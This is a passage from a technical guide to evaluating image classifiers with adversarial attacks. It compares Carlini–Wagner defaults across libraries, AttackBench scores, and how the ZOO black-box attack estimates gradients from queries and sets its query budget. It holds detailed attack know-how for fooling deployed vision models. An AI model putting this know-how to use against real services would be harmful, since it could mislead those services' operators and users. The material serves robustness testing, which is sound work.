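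Galloway and colleagues saw a considerable benefit from adversarial training between 10 and 100 iterations of the attack. After 100 iterations, the largest binarised network still classified 22 ± 3% of the attacked images correctly, and its adversarially trained version 29 ± 3%. By 1,000 iterations, both classified 19 ± 3% correctly, so the apparent gain had come from stopping the attack too soon.

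After 100 iterations, however, the mean L2 distance was 3.2 for the ordinary binarised network and 2.4 for the adversarially trained one. By that measure, adversarial training had made the network weaker, so a tester could have reported either that or the opposite from the same short run.

The problem did not appear in networks with ordinary weights. After 100 iterations, all but two of them had zero accuracy, and the best had 1.8%. A number of iterations that is more than enough for an undefended network can therefore be too small for an unusual one. Another binarised network, which drew some of its weights at random on every pass, fell from 71% accuracy at 100 iterations to 38% at 1,000, with no sign that it had levelled off.

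Galloway and colleagues estimated that 1,000 iterations took about a hundred times as long as training the networks. They also suspected that binarisation was partly masking gradients useful to the attack, so the final 19% does not establish real robustness.

### Defaults in four libraries

Few testers write the attack from scratch, and the libraries they use have very different defaults. The table lists the defaults given in the documentation for Foolbox, CleverHans (*attacks module*) and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART (*art.attacks.evasion*), and in the code for Torchattacks. The CleverHans column is for its older TensorFlow version.

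| | Foolbox | CleverHans | ART | Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial c | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1, never changed |
| Binary search steps | 9 | 5 | 10 | No search, one run |
| Iterations per step | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Early stopping | On | On | No setting listed | Always on |
| Most updates per image | 90,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |

With default settings, the same attack can thus make 90,000 updates in one library and 50 in another, a 1,800-fold difference. If a report gives only the attack's name and the library, readers have to look up the number of updates themselves.

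Foolbox has the most thorough defaults. According to its documentation, early stopping ends a run as soon as the attack finds an adversarial example, which would risk the overshoot described above. Foolbox's good results in the benchmark below suggest that it doesn't actually stop that early. A tester who needs accurate distances can turn early stopping off.

CleverHans's defaults are a reasonable compromise. According to the documentation for an earlier release, also titled CleverHans' *attacks module*, a smaller initial constant gives lower distortion, which fits what Carlini and Wagner found about large values of c.

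ART's limit of ten iterations is the setting most likely to mislead a tester. In each iteration, ART tries several step lengths rather than a fixed one, halving the length up to five times and doubling it up to five times, so it can move the image much further than an ordinary iteration would. Even so, a limit of ten leaves few iterations to bring the image back towards the original once it has crossed the boundary, so testers should raise the limit before trusting the distances.

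Torchattacks leaves out the binary search for c, which its documentation describes as too time-consuming. With c fixed at 1, the attack cannot succeed on an image that needs a larger value, and it may change an image that needs a much smaller value more than necessary. The tester can run the attack several times with different values of c and keep the successful result closest to the original for each image.

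The early-stopping rule in the Torchattacks code also matters on small models. It adds up the loss over the whole batch and checks the total each time another 10% of the iterations is complete. If the total has risen since the last check, the attack stops for every image in the batch, including those for which it has not yet found an adversarial example. The results for one image can therefore depend on which others share its batch.

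Torchattacks also does not shrink the pixel range slightly, as Carlini's program does. A pure black or white pixel therefore starts at w = −∞ or +∞, where the slope is exactly zero, and no number of iterations can change it. This hardly matters for most photographs, but an MNIST digit is mostly black background, so the attack can alter only the grey pixels and its distances tend to be too large. Moving every pixel slightly inside the range before the attack, for example to between 0.000001 and 0.999999, fixes the problem.

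### How AttackBench compares implementations

Differences in defaults make it hard to compare attacks, or even two versions of one attack. Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to remove these differences. It tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks. It assembles a set of models, runs every attack on them, scores each attack on each model, averages the scores over the models, and ranks the attacks.

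AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts forward and backward passes separately. Each attack may use 2,000 queries per image, which is enough for about 1,000 updates in most attacks. Once an attack reaches this limit, the wrapper returns a correct prediction and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish without crashing but cannot make progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example that appears at any point, so an implementation is not penalized for returning its last image instead of its best one.

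Cinà and colleagues kept the default settings for most attacks, but cut Carlini–Wagner's iterations and search steps to fit AttackBench's limit of 2,000 queries. Most versions of the attack use 10,000 iterations in each of several runs, and Foolbox's default settings would take up to 180,000 queries.

The optimality score starts from the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. For each image, Cinà and colleagues take the smallest distance that any of the attacks found, and these distances together give the best known curve. Let A be the clean accuracy and ε₀ the smallest perturbation size at which the best curve reaches zero. The score is

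(A · ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A · ε₀ − area under the best curve)

with both areas measured from zero to ε₀.

If two images are both classified correctly and their best known distances are 0.2 and 0.4, then A = 1, ε₀ = 0.4, and the area under the best curve is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. If an attack finds distances of 0.24 and 0.5, its curve stays at 100% up to 0.24 and at 50% from there to 0.4, which gives an area of 0.32. The attack's score is (0.4 − 0.32) / (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.8, or 80 on the 0 to 100 scale used here.

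An attack can score 95 even if its distances are more than 5% above the best, because the hardest image sets ε₀, which can be far above the typical distance. If most of the best distances are around a fifth of ε₀, an attack whose perturbations are all 20% larger than the best scores about 95. Under the same assumption, a score of 85 means perturbations about 1.6 times the best size, and a score of 65 means about 2.4 times.

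### The same attack in five libraries

The table compares five implementations of the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. AdvLib is a library by Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed. AttackBench's undefended CIFAR-10 model is a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with about 36 million weights, at least fifteen times as many as the small CIFAR-10 network has. It classifies about 95% of test images correctly, compared with 80% for the small network. The last two columns show results for networks trained to resist attacks.

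| Implementation | Forward and backward passes, undefended | Score, undefended | Score, calibrated adversarial training | Success rate, adversarial training with data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLib | 999 + 999 | 96.0 | 81.3 | 99.9% |
| Foolbox | 780 + 780 | 95.8 | 77.0 | 100% |
| CleverHans | 1,000 + 1,000 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 99.2% |
| ART | 475 + 1,524 | 84.8 | 88.6 | 61.2% |
| Torchattacks | 201 + 201 | 65.3 | 44.8 | 72.9% |

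On the undefended network, AdvLib, Foolbox and CleverHans scored almost the same, and the best attack of any kind scored 98.9. About 1,000 updates in total across all search steps were therefore enough for a good result on this network. All five versions fooled it on at least 99.5% of the images, so success rates alone would not have revealed the gap between scores of 96 and 65.

Cinà and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how some programs compute gradients. They note that one Carlini–Wagner implementation calculates the gradients of the two competing logits separately, so it needs two backward passes instead of one. Judging by the pass counts, this is ART, which used three quarters of its queries on backward passes and had far fewer left for updating the image.

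Torchattacks used only 201 passes, about a fifth of its allowance. With a limit of 1,000 iterations, the early-stopping rule would produce this figure if the total loss had risen between the checks at iterations 100 and 200. The fixed c probably also lowered the Torchattacks score, but the benchmark does not separate its effect from that of early stopping.

The libraries rank differently on the defended networks. CleverHans did much better than AdvLib and Foolbox on the network with calibrated adversarial training, which trains a model to give low-confidence predictions on adversarial examples. ART also overtook both. No library is the safest choice for every model, and running a second implementation is an easy way to check the first.

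On the network in the last column, ART failed on almost 39% of the images, even though AttackBench counts successes at any perturbation size. Foolbox fooled the same network on every image, so ART's failures were due to its implementation of the attack. Torchattacks failed on 27%, as the formula for c would suggest if the defended network has shallower gradients and some images need a c above 1.

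The table gives success rates for that network because AttackBench's published scores look unreliable when an attack often fails. On the undefended network, one attack made a single forward pass and succeeded only on the 5.2% of images that the network already misclassified. The formula gives this attack a score of zero, but the published score is 66.2. The scores in the table are safer to rely on because every implementation succeeded on at least 99.4% of the images.

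### Settings for a quick check and for a reported result

A quick check should show whether the attack works at all and roughly how large the distances are. A reported result needs distances that would hardly change with more computation. The settings below are a judgement based on the evidence above, for networks of the size that Carlini and Wagner used.

| Setting | Quick check | Reported result |
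|---|---|---|
| Images | 100 | 1,000 |
| Targets | Untargeted | All nine wrong classes, keeping the closest result |
| Initial c | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Binary search steps | 5 | 9 |
| Iterations per step | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Early stopping | On, if it waits for the loss to stop falling | Off |
| Restarts | None | A few, on the images with the largest distances |
| Updates per image, before restarts | 5,000 | 810,000 |

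The quick check takes 500,000 updates and the full test 810 million. On a graphics processor that updates 100,000 small images per second, the quick check takes five seconds and the full test about two and a quarter hours. An untargeted attack cuts the full test's time to a ninth, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Cutting the iterations to 1,000 saves slightly more time, but on an unusual or defended network it risks the kind of false gain Galloway and colleagues saw.

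Before reporting the result, the tester should rerun 100 of the images with twice as many iterations. If the mean distance falls by more than 1 or 2%, the first run was too short. Any image that still has no adversarial example needs more search steps, so that c can grow larger, because a large enough perturbation can always change the label. The report should give the library and its version along with every setting in the table.

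## How ZOO attacks a model without gradients

The Carlini–Wagner attack needs access to the inside of the network because it computes its loss from the logits and its gradient by backpropagation. ZOO replaces both with calculations on the probabilities that the network returns. The rest of the problem stays the same, including the distance term, the limits on pixel values and the binary search for c.

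### Log-probabilities in place of logits

For a target class t, Chen and colleagues use the loss

f(x) = max( max over i ≠ t of log F(x)ᵢ − log F(x)ₜ , −κ )

where F(x)ᵢ is the probability of class i and log is the natural logarithm. This is the Carlini–Wagner formula with log F in place of Z. Taking the logarithm of the softmax function gives the effect of the swap. If S is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, then

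log Fᵢ = log( exp(Zᵢ) / S ) = Zᵢ − log S

The term log S is the same for every class, so it cancels when one class is subtracted from another:

log Fᵢ − log Fₜ = (Zᵢ − log S) − (Zₜ − log S) = Zᵢ − Zₜ

ZOO's loss is therefore exactly the Carlini–Wagner loss, and a given κ sets the same margin in both. For the earlier logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, log S is 2.417 and the log-probabilities are −0.417, −1.417 and −2.317. Class 1 leads class 2 by 1.0 in both logits and log-probabilities. The same is true of the untargeted loss.

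Chen and colleagues introduced the formula as a new loss and gave a different reason for using the logarithm. A well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and the logarithm reduces that dominance while keeping the classes in order. *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks* (2017) made the same substitution and derived the exact equality. The log-probabilities do not give the logits directly, because log S is unknown and changes from image to image. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) uses the mean of the log-probabilities to remove log S and recovers a close approximation of the logits. ZOO can skip that step because it needs only the differences between logits.

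Without the logarithm, the loss would be the probability difference that did badly in Carlini and Wagner's comparison. In a two-class network where the correct class leads by 14 logits, the slope of the probability difference with respect to that lead is about 0.0000017, while the slope of the log-probability difference is 1. Some software omits the logarithm, so a tester should check for it. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.zeroth_order_optimization*, a version of ZOO for tabular data, subtracts the raw probabilities.

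The equality holds only if the probabilities are exact. In the example above, if a model returns 0.66 and 0.24, the difference in logarithms is 1.01 instead of 1.0. If the model rounds to four decimal places, any probability below 0.00005 becomes zero. Zero has no finite logarithm, so ZOO cannot measure a lead of more than about 10 logits.

### A slope from two queries

ZOO's other change is to measure the gradient from outside. To find out how the loss depends on one number in the picture, the attack raises that number by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and queries the model both times. The estimated slope is

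ĝᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position i. Mathematicians had long used this formula, the symmetric difference quotient. *Prior Convictions* (2018) credits Chen and colleagues with the first black-box attack to use finite differences in this basic form.

Suppose that a two-class model's lead for the correct class depends on one pixel v as 2v³, with the other pixels held fixed. The attacker doesn't know this formula. At v = 0.5 the true slope is 6v² = 1.5. With h = 0.1, the attacker proceeds as follows:

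1. Set the pixel to 0.6 and query the model. It returns 0.6064 for the correct class and 0.3936 for the other, so the loss is log(0.6064 / 0.3936) = 0.432.
2. Set the pixel to 0.4 and query again. The probabilities are 0.5320 and 0.4680, so the loss is 0.128.
3. Divide the difference by 2h. The estimate is 0.304 / 0.2 = 1.52.

With h = 0.1, the error is 0.02. With h = 0.01 and exact probabilities, the estimate is 1.5002 and the error is 0.0002. Making the step ten times smaller makes the error a hundred times smaller, because the error is of order h². The one-sided estimate needs fewer model queries, but at h = 0.1 it would compare 0.6 with the original 0.5 and give 1.82. Its error shrinks only in proportion to h, whereas using a point on each side cancels the largest error term.

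One more query, of the unshifted image, also gives the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope itself changes:

ĥᵢ = ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / h²

In the example this is (0.432 − 0.5 + 0.128) / 0.01 = 6, which matches the true value of 12v. The unshifted image is the same for every pixel, so the attack has to query it only once. Estimating the slopes for 128 numbers takes 256 queries, and estimating all 128 second derivatives as well brings the total to 257.

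### How small the step can be

Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001. At that size the h² error is negligible, but rounding causes a larger one. Single precision, the 32-bit format that many networks run in, keeps about seven significant digits. If the loss is around 10, rounding can change the difference between two losses by about one millionth. Dividing by 2h gives a slope error of about 0.005, which is usually tolerable. The second derivative divides by h², or 0.00000001, so the same rounding gives an error of about 100, and a second derivative computed in single precision may be mostly noise.

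Chen and colleagues accept some inaccuracy in the slope because attacks can succeed without exact gradients. Their example is the fast gradient sign method, an earlier attack that uses only the sign of each slope. This is a good argument when the goal is to find some adversarial example, but a weaker one when the goal is to find the closest, because the attack then has to balance the slope of the loss against the slope of the distance.

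The step h must also be large enough to change the input the model receives. An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, spaced 0.0039 apart, so a shift of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of a level. If an interface accepts only such files, both shifted pictures usually round to the same file and the estimated slope is zero. A tester using such an interface needs an h of at least one level. Holistic AI's default of 0.2 is much larger and would give a slope of 1.58 in the example above.

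### Why ZOO updates a few pixels at a time

Estimating the whole gradient takes two queries for each number in the picture. An MNIST digit needs 1,568 queries, a CIFAR-10 photograph needs 6,144, and a 299 × 299 colour image for Inception-v3, a large classifier, needs 536,406. Chen and colleagues report that one query of Inception-v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 10 milliseconds per query, one gradient would take an hour and a half, and gradient descent typically needs hundreds of gradients. Backpropagation computes each gradient in a single backward pass.

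ZOO uses coordinate descent. A coordinate is one of the numbers that the attack can change, so a colour pixel has three. The attack picks a coordinate at random, uses two queries to estimate how steeply the loss changes with it, updates it immediately, and picks another. Chen and colleagues compare this to training a network on small batches of pictures instead of the whole training set at once.

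In practice, ZOO updates 128 coordinates per iteration, because a graphics processor can evaluate the shifted images together. That is about a sixth of the coordinates in an MNIST image and a twenty-fourth of those in a CIFAR-10 image. Carlini–Wagner updates every coordinate in each iteration, so the two attacks' iteration counts are not comparable.

Coordinate descent doesn't make a slope any cheaper. Visiting every coordinate once still costs as many queries as a full gradient, though the attack can use each estimate straight away. Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018), in *AutoZOOM*, a follow-up by a team that included several of ZOO's inventors, blamed this one-coordinate-at-a-time approach for ZOO's high query count. They shifted all the coordinates together in a random direction u and used

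g = b · ( f(x + βu) − f(x) ) / β · u

where β is the size of the shift and b a scaling factor. One such estimate is crude. It gives the slope along u and nothing about any direction at right angles to it. But it moves the whole picture after two queries, and the attack can average over more directions once it has found an adversarial example. Combined with a smaller search space, this cut the mean number of queries by at least 93% compared with ZOO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

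### ZOO-ADAM

Chen and colleagues tried two rules for turning the estimates into changes to the picture. ZOO-ADAM applies the Adam optimiser separately to each coordinate. For every coordinate it stores a running average M of the slope, a running average v of the squared slope, and a count T of the updates so far. The steps for one value of c are:

1. Start from the original image, with M, v and T at zero for every coordinate.
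2. Pick 128 coordinates at random.
3. Make two copies of the current image for each of them, one with the coordinate raised by h and one with it lowered by h. Query the model on all 256 copies.
4. Compute the loss for each copy, including the squared distance from the original, and estimate the 128 slopes.
5. For each chosen coordinate, add 1 to T, replace M by 0.9M + 0.1ĝ, and replace v by 0.999v + 0.001ĝ².
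6. Divide M by 1 − 0.9ᵀ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵀ. This corrects for both averages having started at zero.
7. Change the coordinate by −η times the corrected M divided by the square root of the corrected v, where η is the step size.
8. Go back to step 2 until the iterations run out or the loss stops falling, keeping the closest adversarial example found.

For the pixel in the example, the estimated slope is about 1.5. The first update sets M to 0.15 and v to 0.00225. The corrections raise them to 1.5 and 2.25, so with η = 0.01 the pixel changes by −0.01 × 1.5 / √2.25 = −0.01, from 0.5 to 0.49. A slope of 0.003 would have produced almost the same change. The first update to any coordinate depends almost entirely on the sign of its estimated slope, which helps explain why ZOO can work with rough estimates. It also means that the first time the attack picks a pixel, an estimate that is pure noise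 moves it about as far as a real slope would.

### ZOO-Newton

ZOO-Newton uses the second derivative as well. Newton's method treats the loss along one coordinate as a parabola, whose lowest point is ĝ/ĥ away. The attack replaces steps 5 to 7 with a simpler rule:

- if ĥ is positive, change the coordinate by −η · ĝ/ĥ
- if ĥ is zero or negative, change it by −η · ĝ

The exception is necessary because dividing by a negative second derivative would reverse the step and change the pixel in the direction that increases the loss.

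In the example with c = 1, the squared distance adds nothing to the slope at the starting image but adds 2 to the second derivative, making it 8, so the bottom of the parabola is 1.5 / 8 ≈ 0.19 away. Chen and colleagues used η = 0.01 for both rules, so ZOO-Newton would lower the pixel by only 0.0019, about a fifth of ZOO-ADAM's step.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, ZOO-ADAM was faster than ZOO-Newton and usually found adversarial examples closer to the original image. According to the instructions published with their code, ZOO-ADAM needs well-tuned parameters, and ZOO-Newton is more stable near the best solution. The rounding noise calculated above may partly explain why the second derivative didn't help more, although their experiments don't test this. ZOO-ADAM is the sensible default for a small classifier.

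### Black and white pixels

Carlini and Wagner's tanh method adjusts a number w for each pixel, so ZOO has to shift w by h and query the resulting images. This works well for a mid-grey pixel, where a shift of 0.0001 in w changes the pixel by 0.00005, which is enough to change the model's output.

The slope estimate fails for a black pixel. In Carlini's code, which ZOO's code builds on, such a pixel starts where tanh is almost flat, so shifting w by 0.0001 in either direction changes the pixel by only 5 × 10⁻¹¹. The code stores black as roughly −0.5, where neighboring single-precision numbers are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ apart, some 600 times the size of that change. Both shifted images therefore normally round to the original, so the model returns the same probabilities for both and the estimated slope is exactly zero.

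The white-box attack still works in the same situation because backpropagation returns a very small but nonzero slope. Adam can scale that up, but it can't scale up ZOO's estimate of zero. On an MNIST digit, ZOO with tanh could change little more than the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes.

Chen and colleagues noticed these vanishing estimates and dropped tanh for MNIST. Instead, the attack changes pixel values directly and clips them to between 0 and 1 after each update. A shift of h then changes a black pixel as much as a grey one. They kept tanh for CIFAR-10 because few pixels in the photographs are close to pure black or white and the attack converged faster with it. They published no figures for the difference in speed. By the same reasoning, clipping is the safer choice for other images with large areas of pure black or white, such as scanned text.

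Holistic AI's code clips the perturbation, instead of the altered input, to the data's lower and upper limits. If the data run from 0 to 1, the stored perturbation can never be negative, so the attack can raise a value but not lower it. The pixel in the worked example has to get darker for the attack to make progress, so this version could not use it. A tester can catch such errors by checking that a ZOO run has made some pixels brighter and others darker.

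### Devices for large images

An Inception-v3 image has 268,203 coordinates, so even coordinate descent is slow. ZOO updates 128 coordinates per iteration and would need almost 2,100 iterations to visit each one once. Chen and colleagues added four techniques to speed this up.

ZOO reduces the attack space by optimising a small noise image, for example 32 × 32 pixels with three colour channels, and enlarging it to 299 × 299 before adding it to the full-resolution photograph. This cuts the number of coordinates to optimise from 268,203 to 3,072. However, enlarged noise is always smooth, and there may be no smooth perturbation that changes the label.

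**Hierarchical enlargement.** To get around that limit, the attack starts with 32 × 32 noise and keeps its progress by enlarging that same noise to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 when the loss stops falling.

Pixels near the main object usually matter more than those in the corners, so ZOO uses importance sampling to choose which coordinates to update. It divides the noise into 8 × 8 regions, finds the largest change so far in each, and picks coordinates with probability proportional to that change. If the largest change is 0.2 in one region and 0.05 in another, ZOO is four times as likely to pick a coordinate in the first region as one in the second. It updates these probabilities every few iterations.

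**Resetting Adam.** Once the target class has the highest score, the loss f reaches zero and the attack should focus on reducing the distance. Chen and colleagues found that it instead kept pushing the probabilities apart, which they attributed to out-of-date averages. In a 128 × 128 colour noise image, uniform sampling reaches each coordinate about once every 384 iterations. Since M mainly reflects a coordinate's last ten or so updates, it can contain slopes from almost 4,000 iterations ago. The attack therefore clears M, v and T when it finds its first adversarial example.

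### Results on Inception-v3

For the untargeted test, Chen and colleagues used 150 ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly. They fixed c at 10, since a binary search would have taken too long, and kept the noise at 32 × 32 throughout. Each attack ran for at most 1,500 iterations, or about 20 minutes. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of the images with a mean L2 distance of 1.20. The white-box Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on all of them with a mean of 0.37, so ZOO's perturbations were about three times as large. The restricted noise, the short run and the estimated slopes could all have contributed, but the experiment does not show how much each one did. Chen and colleagues expected longer runs to raise ZOO's success rate and lower its mean distance.

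The ZOO paper tested its techniques on a single hard case, a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. The goal was to make Inception-v3 classify the photograph as a grand piano, a class to which the model had given a probability of 0.0006%. The attack ran for 20,000 iterations, about 260 minutes, and increased the resolution of the noise at iterations 2,000 and 10,000.

| Devices in use | First success | Final L2 distance |
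|---|---|---|
| All four | Iteration 15,227 | 3.43 |
| No importance sampling | Iteration 17,403 | 3.63 |
| No reset of Adam | Iteration 15,227 | 3.48 |
| No hierarchical enlargement | None | – |

The attack failed without hierarchical enlargement. Importance sampling reduced the final distance by about 6%, and the reset reduced it by less than 2%, but one image is too few to tell whether gains of that size are typical. The attack succeeded only narrowly, making grand piano the most likely of the 1,000 classes with a probability of just over 0.6%. A service that rejected low-confidence answers would have rejected this one.

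### Small images need fewer devices

Chen and colleagues left out the reduced attack space, hierarchical enlargement and importance sampling on MNIST and CIFAR-10 because the images are already small. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 coordinates, as many as the smallest noise image in the Inception-v3 tests, and an MNIST digit has 784. Shrinking the noise further would rule out perturbations without saving many queries. On large photographs, they also left out importance sampling while the attack space was 32 × 32, so that the attack would search the whole space. Their code has a separate option for resetting Adam, which is off in the example command for MNIST.

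The original code is awkward to run today because Chen and colleagues tested it with TensorFlow 1.2 and 1.3, and its owner archived it in July 2024. Most testers will use a library instead, where the defaults may suit large photographs better than small images. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses 128 coordinates and h = 0.0001, as the paper does, but it turns on resizing and importance sampling by default. Its resizing starts at 32 × 32, which would enlarge a 28 × 28 digit and raise the number of coordinates from 784 to 1,024. Testers should turn both options off for a small classifier.

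## Setting ZOO's iterations and query budget

ZOO updates only some of the pixel values in each iteration, so the number of iterations is hard to interpret without knowing how many values the image has and how many the attack updates at a time. The ZOO paper's experiment on small images is a good starting point because it gives distances for ZOO and Carlini–Wagner on the same networks.

### The original experiment on small images

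Chen and colleagues attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks described earlier. For each dataset, they ran untargeted attacks on 200 random test images. They also ran 900 targeted attacks, one toward each of the nine wrong classes for each of 100 images.

ZOO and Carlini–Wagner both used a step size of 0.01 and up to nine binary search steps, starting from c = 0.01. A search step ended early if the loss had not fallen for 100 iterations. Carlini–Wagner ran for at most 1,000 iterations per search step. ZOO ran for at most 3,000 on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, and updated 128 coordinates in each iteration. The table gives success rates and mean L2 distances.

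| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner (white-box) | 100%, 1.48 | 100%, 2.01 | 100%, 0.18 | 100%, 0.38 |
| ZOO-ADAM | 100%, 1.50 | 98.9%, 1.99 | 100%, 0.20 | 96.8%, 0.40 |
| ZOO-Newton | 100%, 1.52 | 98.9%, 2.06 | 100%, 0.24 | 97.0%, 0.54 |
| Substitute + Carlini–Wagner | 33.3%, 3.61 | 26.7%, 5.27 | 25.3%, 2.97 | 5.3%, 5.74 |
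| Substitute + fast gradient sign | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |

In the untargeted tests, ZOO-ADAM's mean distance was 1% longer than Carlini–Wagner's on MNIST and 11% longer on CIFAR-10. In the targeted MNIST test it was 1% shorter. That result doesn't show that ZOO is the better attack, because ZOO had three times as many iterations there and its mean presumably leaves out the ten or so attacks that failed, which were probably the hardest.

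The white-box attack could also have done better with more iterations. Using 10,000 per search step, Carlini and Wagner measured mean distances of 1.76 and 0.33 for random targets, against 2.01 and 0.38 here. The two tests used different images, so the shorter run may explain only part of that gap. The experiment shows only that ZOO can match a fairly short Carlini–Wagner run, which is a weaker result than matching the attack at its best.

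On one graphics processor, an untargeted ZOO-ADAM attack took 1.4 minutes on MNIST and 3.4 minutes on CIFAR-10, about 3 and 17 times as long as the Carlini–Wagner attack. Targeted ZOO-ADAM attacks averaged 1.6 and 4.0 minutes, so 900 of them would take about 24 hours on MNIST and 59 hours on CIFAR-10.

The last two rows of the table show results for the older approach of attacking a substitute network. Chen and colleagues trained the substitutes on 150 held-out test images, expanded in five rounds with altered copies. They gave each substitute the same architecture as the hidden network, an advantage that a real attacker might not have. Most of the adversarial examples still failed to transfer, except those made with the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, where 76.1% transferred. That attack could change every number in the image by 0.4, which without clipping is an L2 distance of about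 22, more than a hundred times ZOO's mean.

Substitute models have the advantage of speed. Training one took six to eight minutes, and the fast gradient sign method then took a few thousandths of a second per image.

### From iterations to visits per pixel

Two formulas turn ZOO's settings into figures that a tester can compare:

visits per coordinate = iterations × coordinates per iteration / coordinates in the image

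queries per search step = iterations × (2 × coordinates per iteration + 1)

The extra query in each iteration checks whether the current image already fools the model. On MNIST, 3,000 iterations of 128 coordinates make 384,000 updates, or about 490 for each of the 784 pixels, and use 771,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 iterations update each of the image's 3,072 numbers about 42 times and use 257,000 queries. For one image and one target, nine full search steps take up to 6.9 million queries on MNIST and 2.3 million on CIFAR-10. An online service that answers ten queries per second would need eight days for the MNIST search.

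The number of visits limits how far a pixel can move. With ZOO-ADAM, one visit typically changes a coordinate by no more than about the step size, here 0.01. On MNIST, 490 visits are enough to take a pixel from black to white several times over. On CIFAR-10, 42 visits can move the tanh variable w by about 0.42, which takes a mid-grey pixel from 0.5 to about 0.7. The mean CIFAR-10 perturbation of 0.20 is only 0.004 per coordinate if spread evenly, so 42 visits allow much larger changes. They may still be too few for the attack to converge on the smallest perturbation, which could explain part of the 11% gap to Carlini–Wagner.

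ZOO-Newton seems to need more visits. With a step size of 0.01, each visit covers 1% of the remaining way to the bottom of the estimated parabola. If that parabola stayed fixed, 490 visits would cover 99% of the way, but 42 visits would cover only 34%. This fits the results, in which ZOO-Newton nearly matched ZOO-ADAM on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 its mean distance was 18% greater in the untargeted test and 36% greater in the targeted one.

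A tester who wants to repeat the experiment should set the number of iterations explicitly. The example MNIST command that Chen and colleagues published with their code sets nine search steps but uses the program's default number of iterations.

### What early stopping saves

A search step soon stalls if c is too small. Under the 100-iteration rule, a step that stalls immediately uses 25,700 queries on either dataset, which is a thirtieth of a full step on MNIST and a tenth of one on CIFAR-10. If all nine MNIST steps stopped after 600 iterations, the total would be 1.4 million queries instead of 6.9 million. Chen and colleagues reported times but not query counts, so the number of queries saved in their experiment is unknown.

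The right patience also depends on how often the attack updates each input value. In 100 iterations, ZOO updates each MNIST pixel about 16 times but each value in a CIFAR-10 image only about four times. An attack that updates one coordinate per iteration would reach at most 100 of a digit's 784 pixels before stopping.

Stopping at the first adversarial example saves far more. Tu and colleagues counted ZOO's queries in targeted attacks on the same two networks, using a single run of 1,000 iterations. Every 100 iterations, they multiplied c by ten if the attack had not yet succeeded, and halved it otherwise. They continued from the current image when c changed, whereas a binary search starts again from the original.

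| Initial c | MNIST, mean queries to first success | MNIST, mean queries to a set distortion | CIFAR-10, mean queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35,738 | 47,343 | 25,538 |
| 1 | 16,533 | 31,322 | 11,663 |
| 10 | 13,325 | 41,302 | 10,015 |

A large c made the attack succeed soonest, but a smaller c reached a small perturbation sooner. On MNIST, the first adversarial examples had 39% more distortion with c = 10 than with c = 0.1, and the attack then used many queries to reduce it. Starting at 0.1 also wasted queries, because many of the attacks probably needed a larger c to succeed. The average first success came at about iteration 140, after c had risen to 1.

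ZOO succeeded in 99.4% of these attacks on MNIST and 97.0% on CIFAR-10, about the same as in the original experiment, with at most 256,000 queries per attack. But Tu and colleagues made the problem easier by optimising a smaller noise image, with 196 coordinates for MNIST and 192 for CIFAR-10. With full-size noise, visiting each coordinate as many times would take 4 times as many queries on MNIST and 16 times as many on CIFAR-10.

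These counts are useful for checking whether ZOO can fool a model, but too low for measuring distances.

### Library defaults

The default settings in software packages are far below those of the original experiment. The table compares them for one image and one search step.

| Settings | Iterations | Coordinates per iteration | Visits per coordinate | Queries per search step | Search steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
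| Original experiment, MNIST | 3,000 | 128 | 490 | 771,000 | 9 |
| Original experiment, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 128 | 42 | 257,000 | 9 |
| ART defaults on an MNIST digit, resizing off | 10 | 128 | 1.6 | 2,570 | 1 |
| ART notebook, two flower measurements | 20 | 1 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| ART notebook, MNIST | 100 | 10 | 1.3 | 2,100 | 20 |
| Holistic AI defaults on an MNIST digit | 20 | 1 | 0.03 | 60 | 10 |

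With the default settings in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), ZOO updates each pixel of a digit fewer than two times on average. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, it reaches only about a third of the channel values. ART also starts the constant c at 0.001 and runs a single search step, so c never rises. ART's documentation describes the initial value as unimportant when there are many search steps, but with one step it can determine whether the attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded on MNIST with c below 0.1, a hundred times ART's value. A default run that fails on most digits is therefore poor evidence that the model is robust.

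The example notebooks for the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) use other values. *Adversarial-Robustness-Toolbox for scikit-learn DecisionTreeClassifier* attacks decision trees trained on iris flower measurements, using 20 iterations of one coordinate each. The flower data have only two measurements per example, so ZOO visits each measurement about ten times, which is reasonable. For MNIST, the same notebook uses 100 iterations of ten coordinates each, but ZOO still visits each pixel an average of only 1.3 times per search step.

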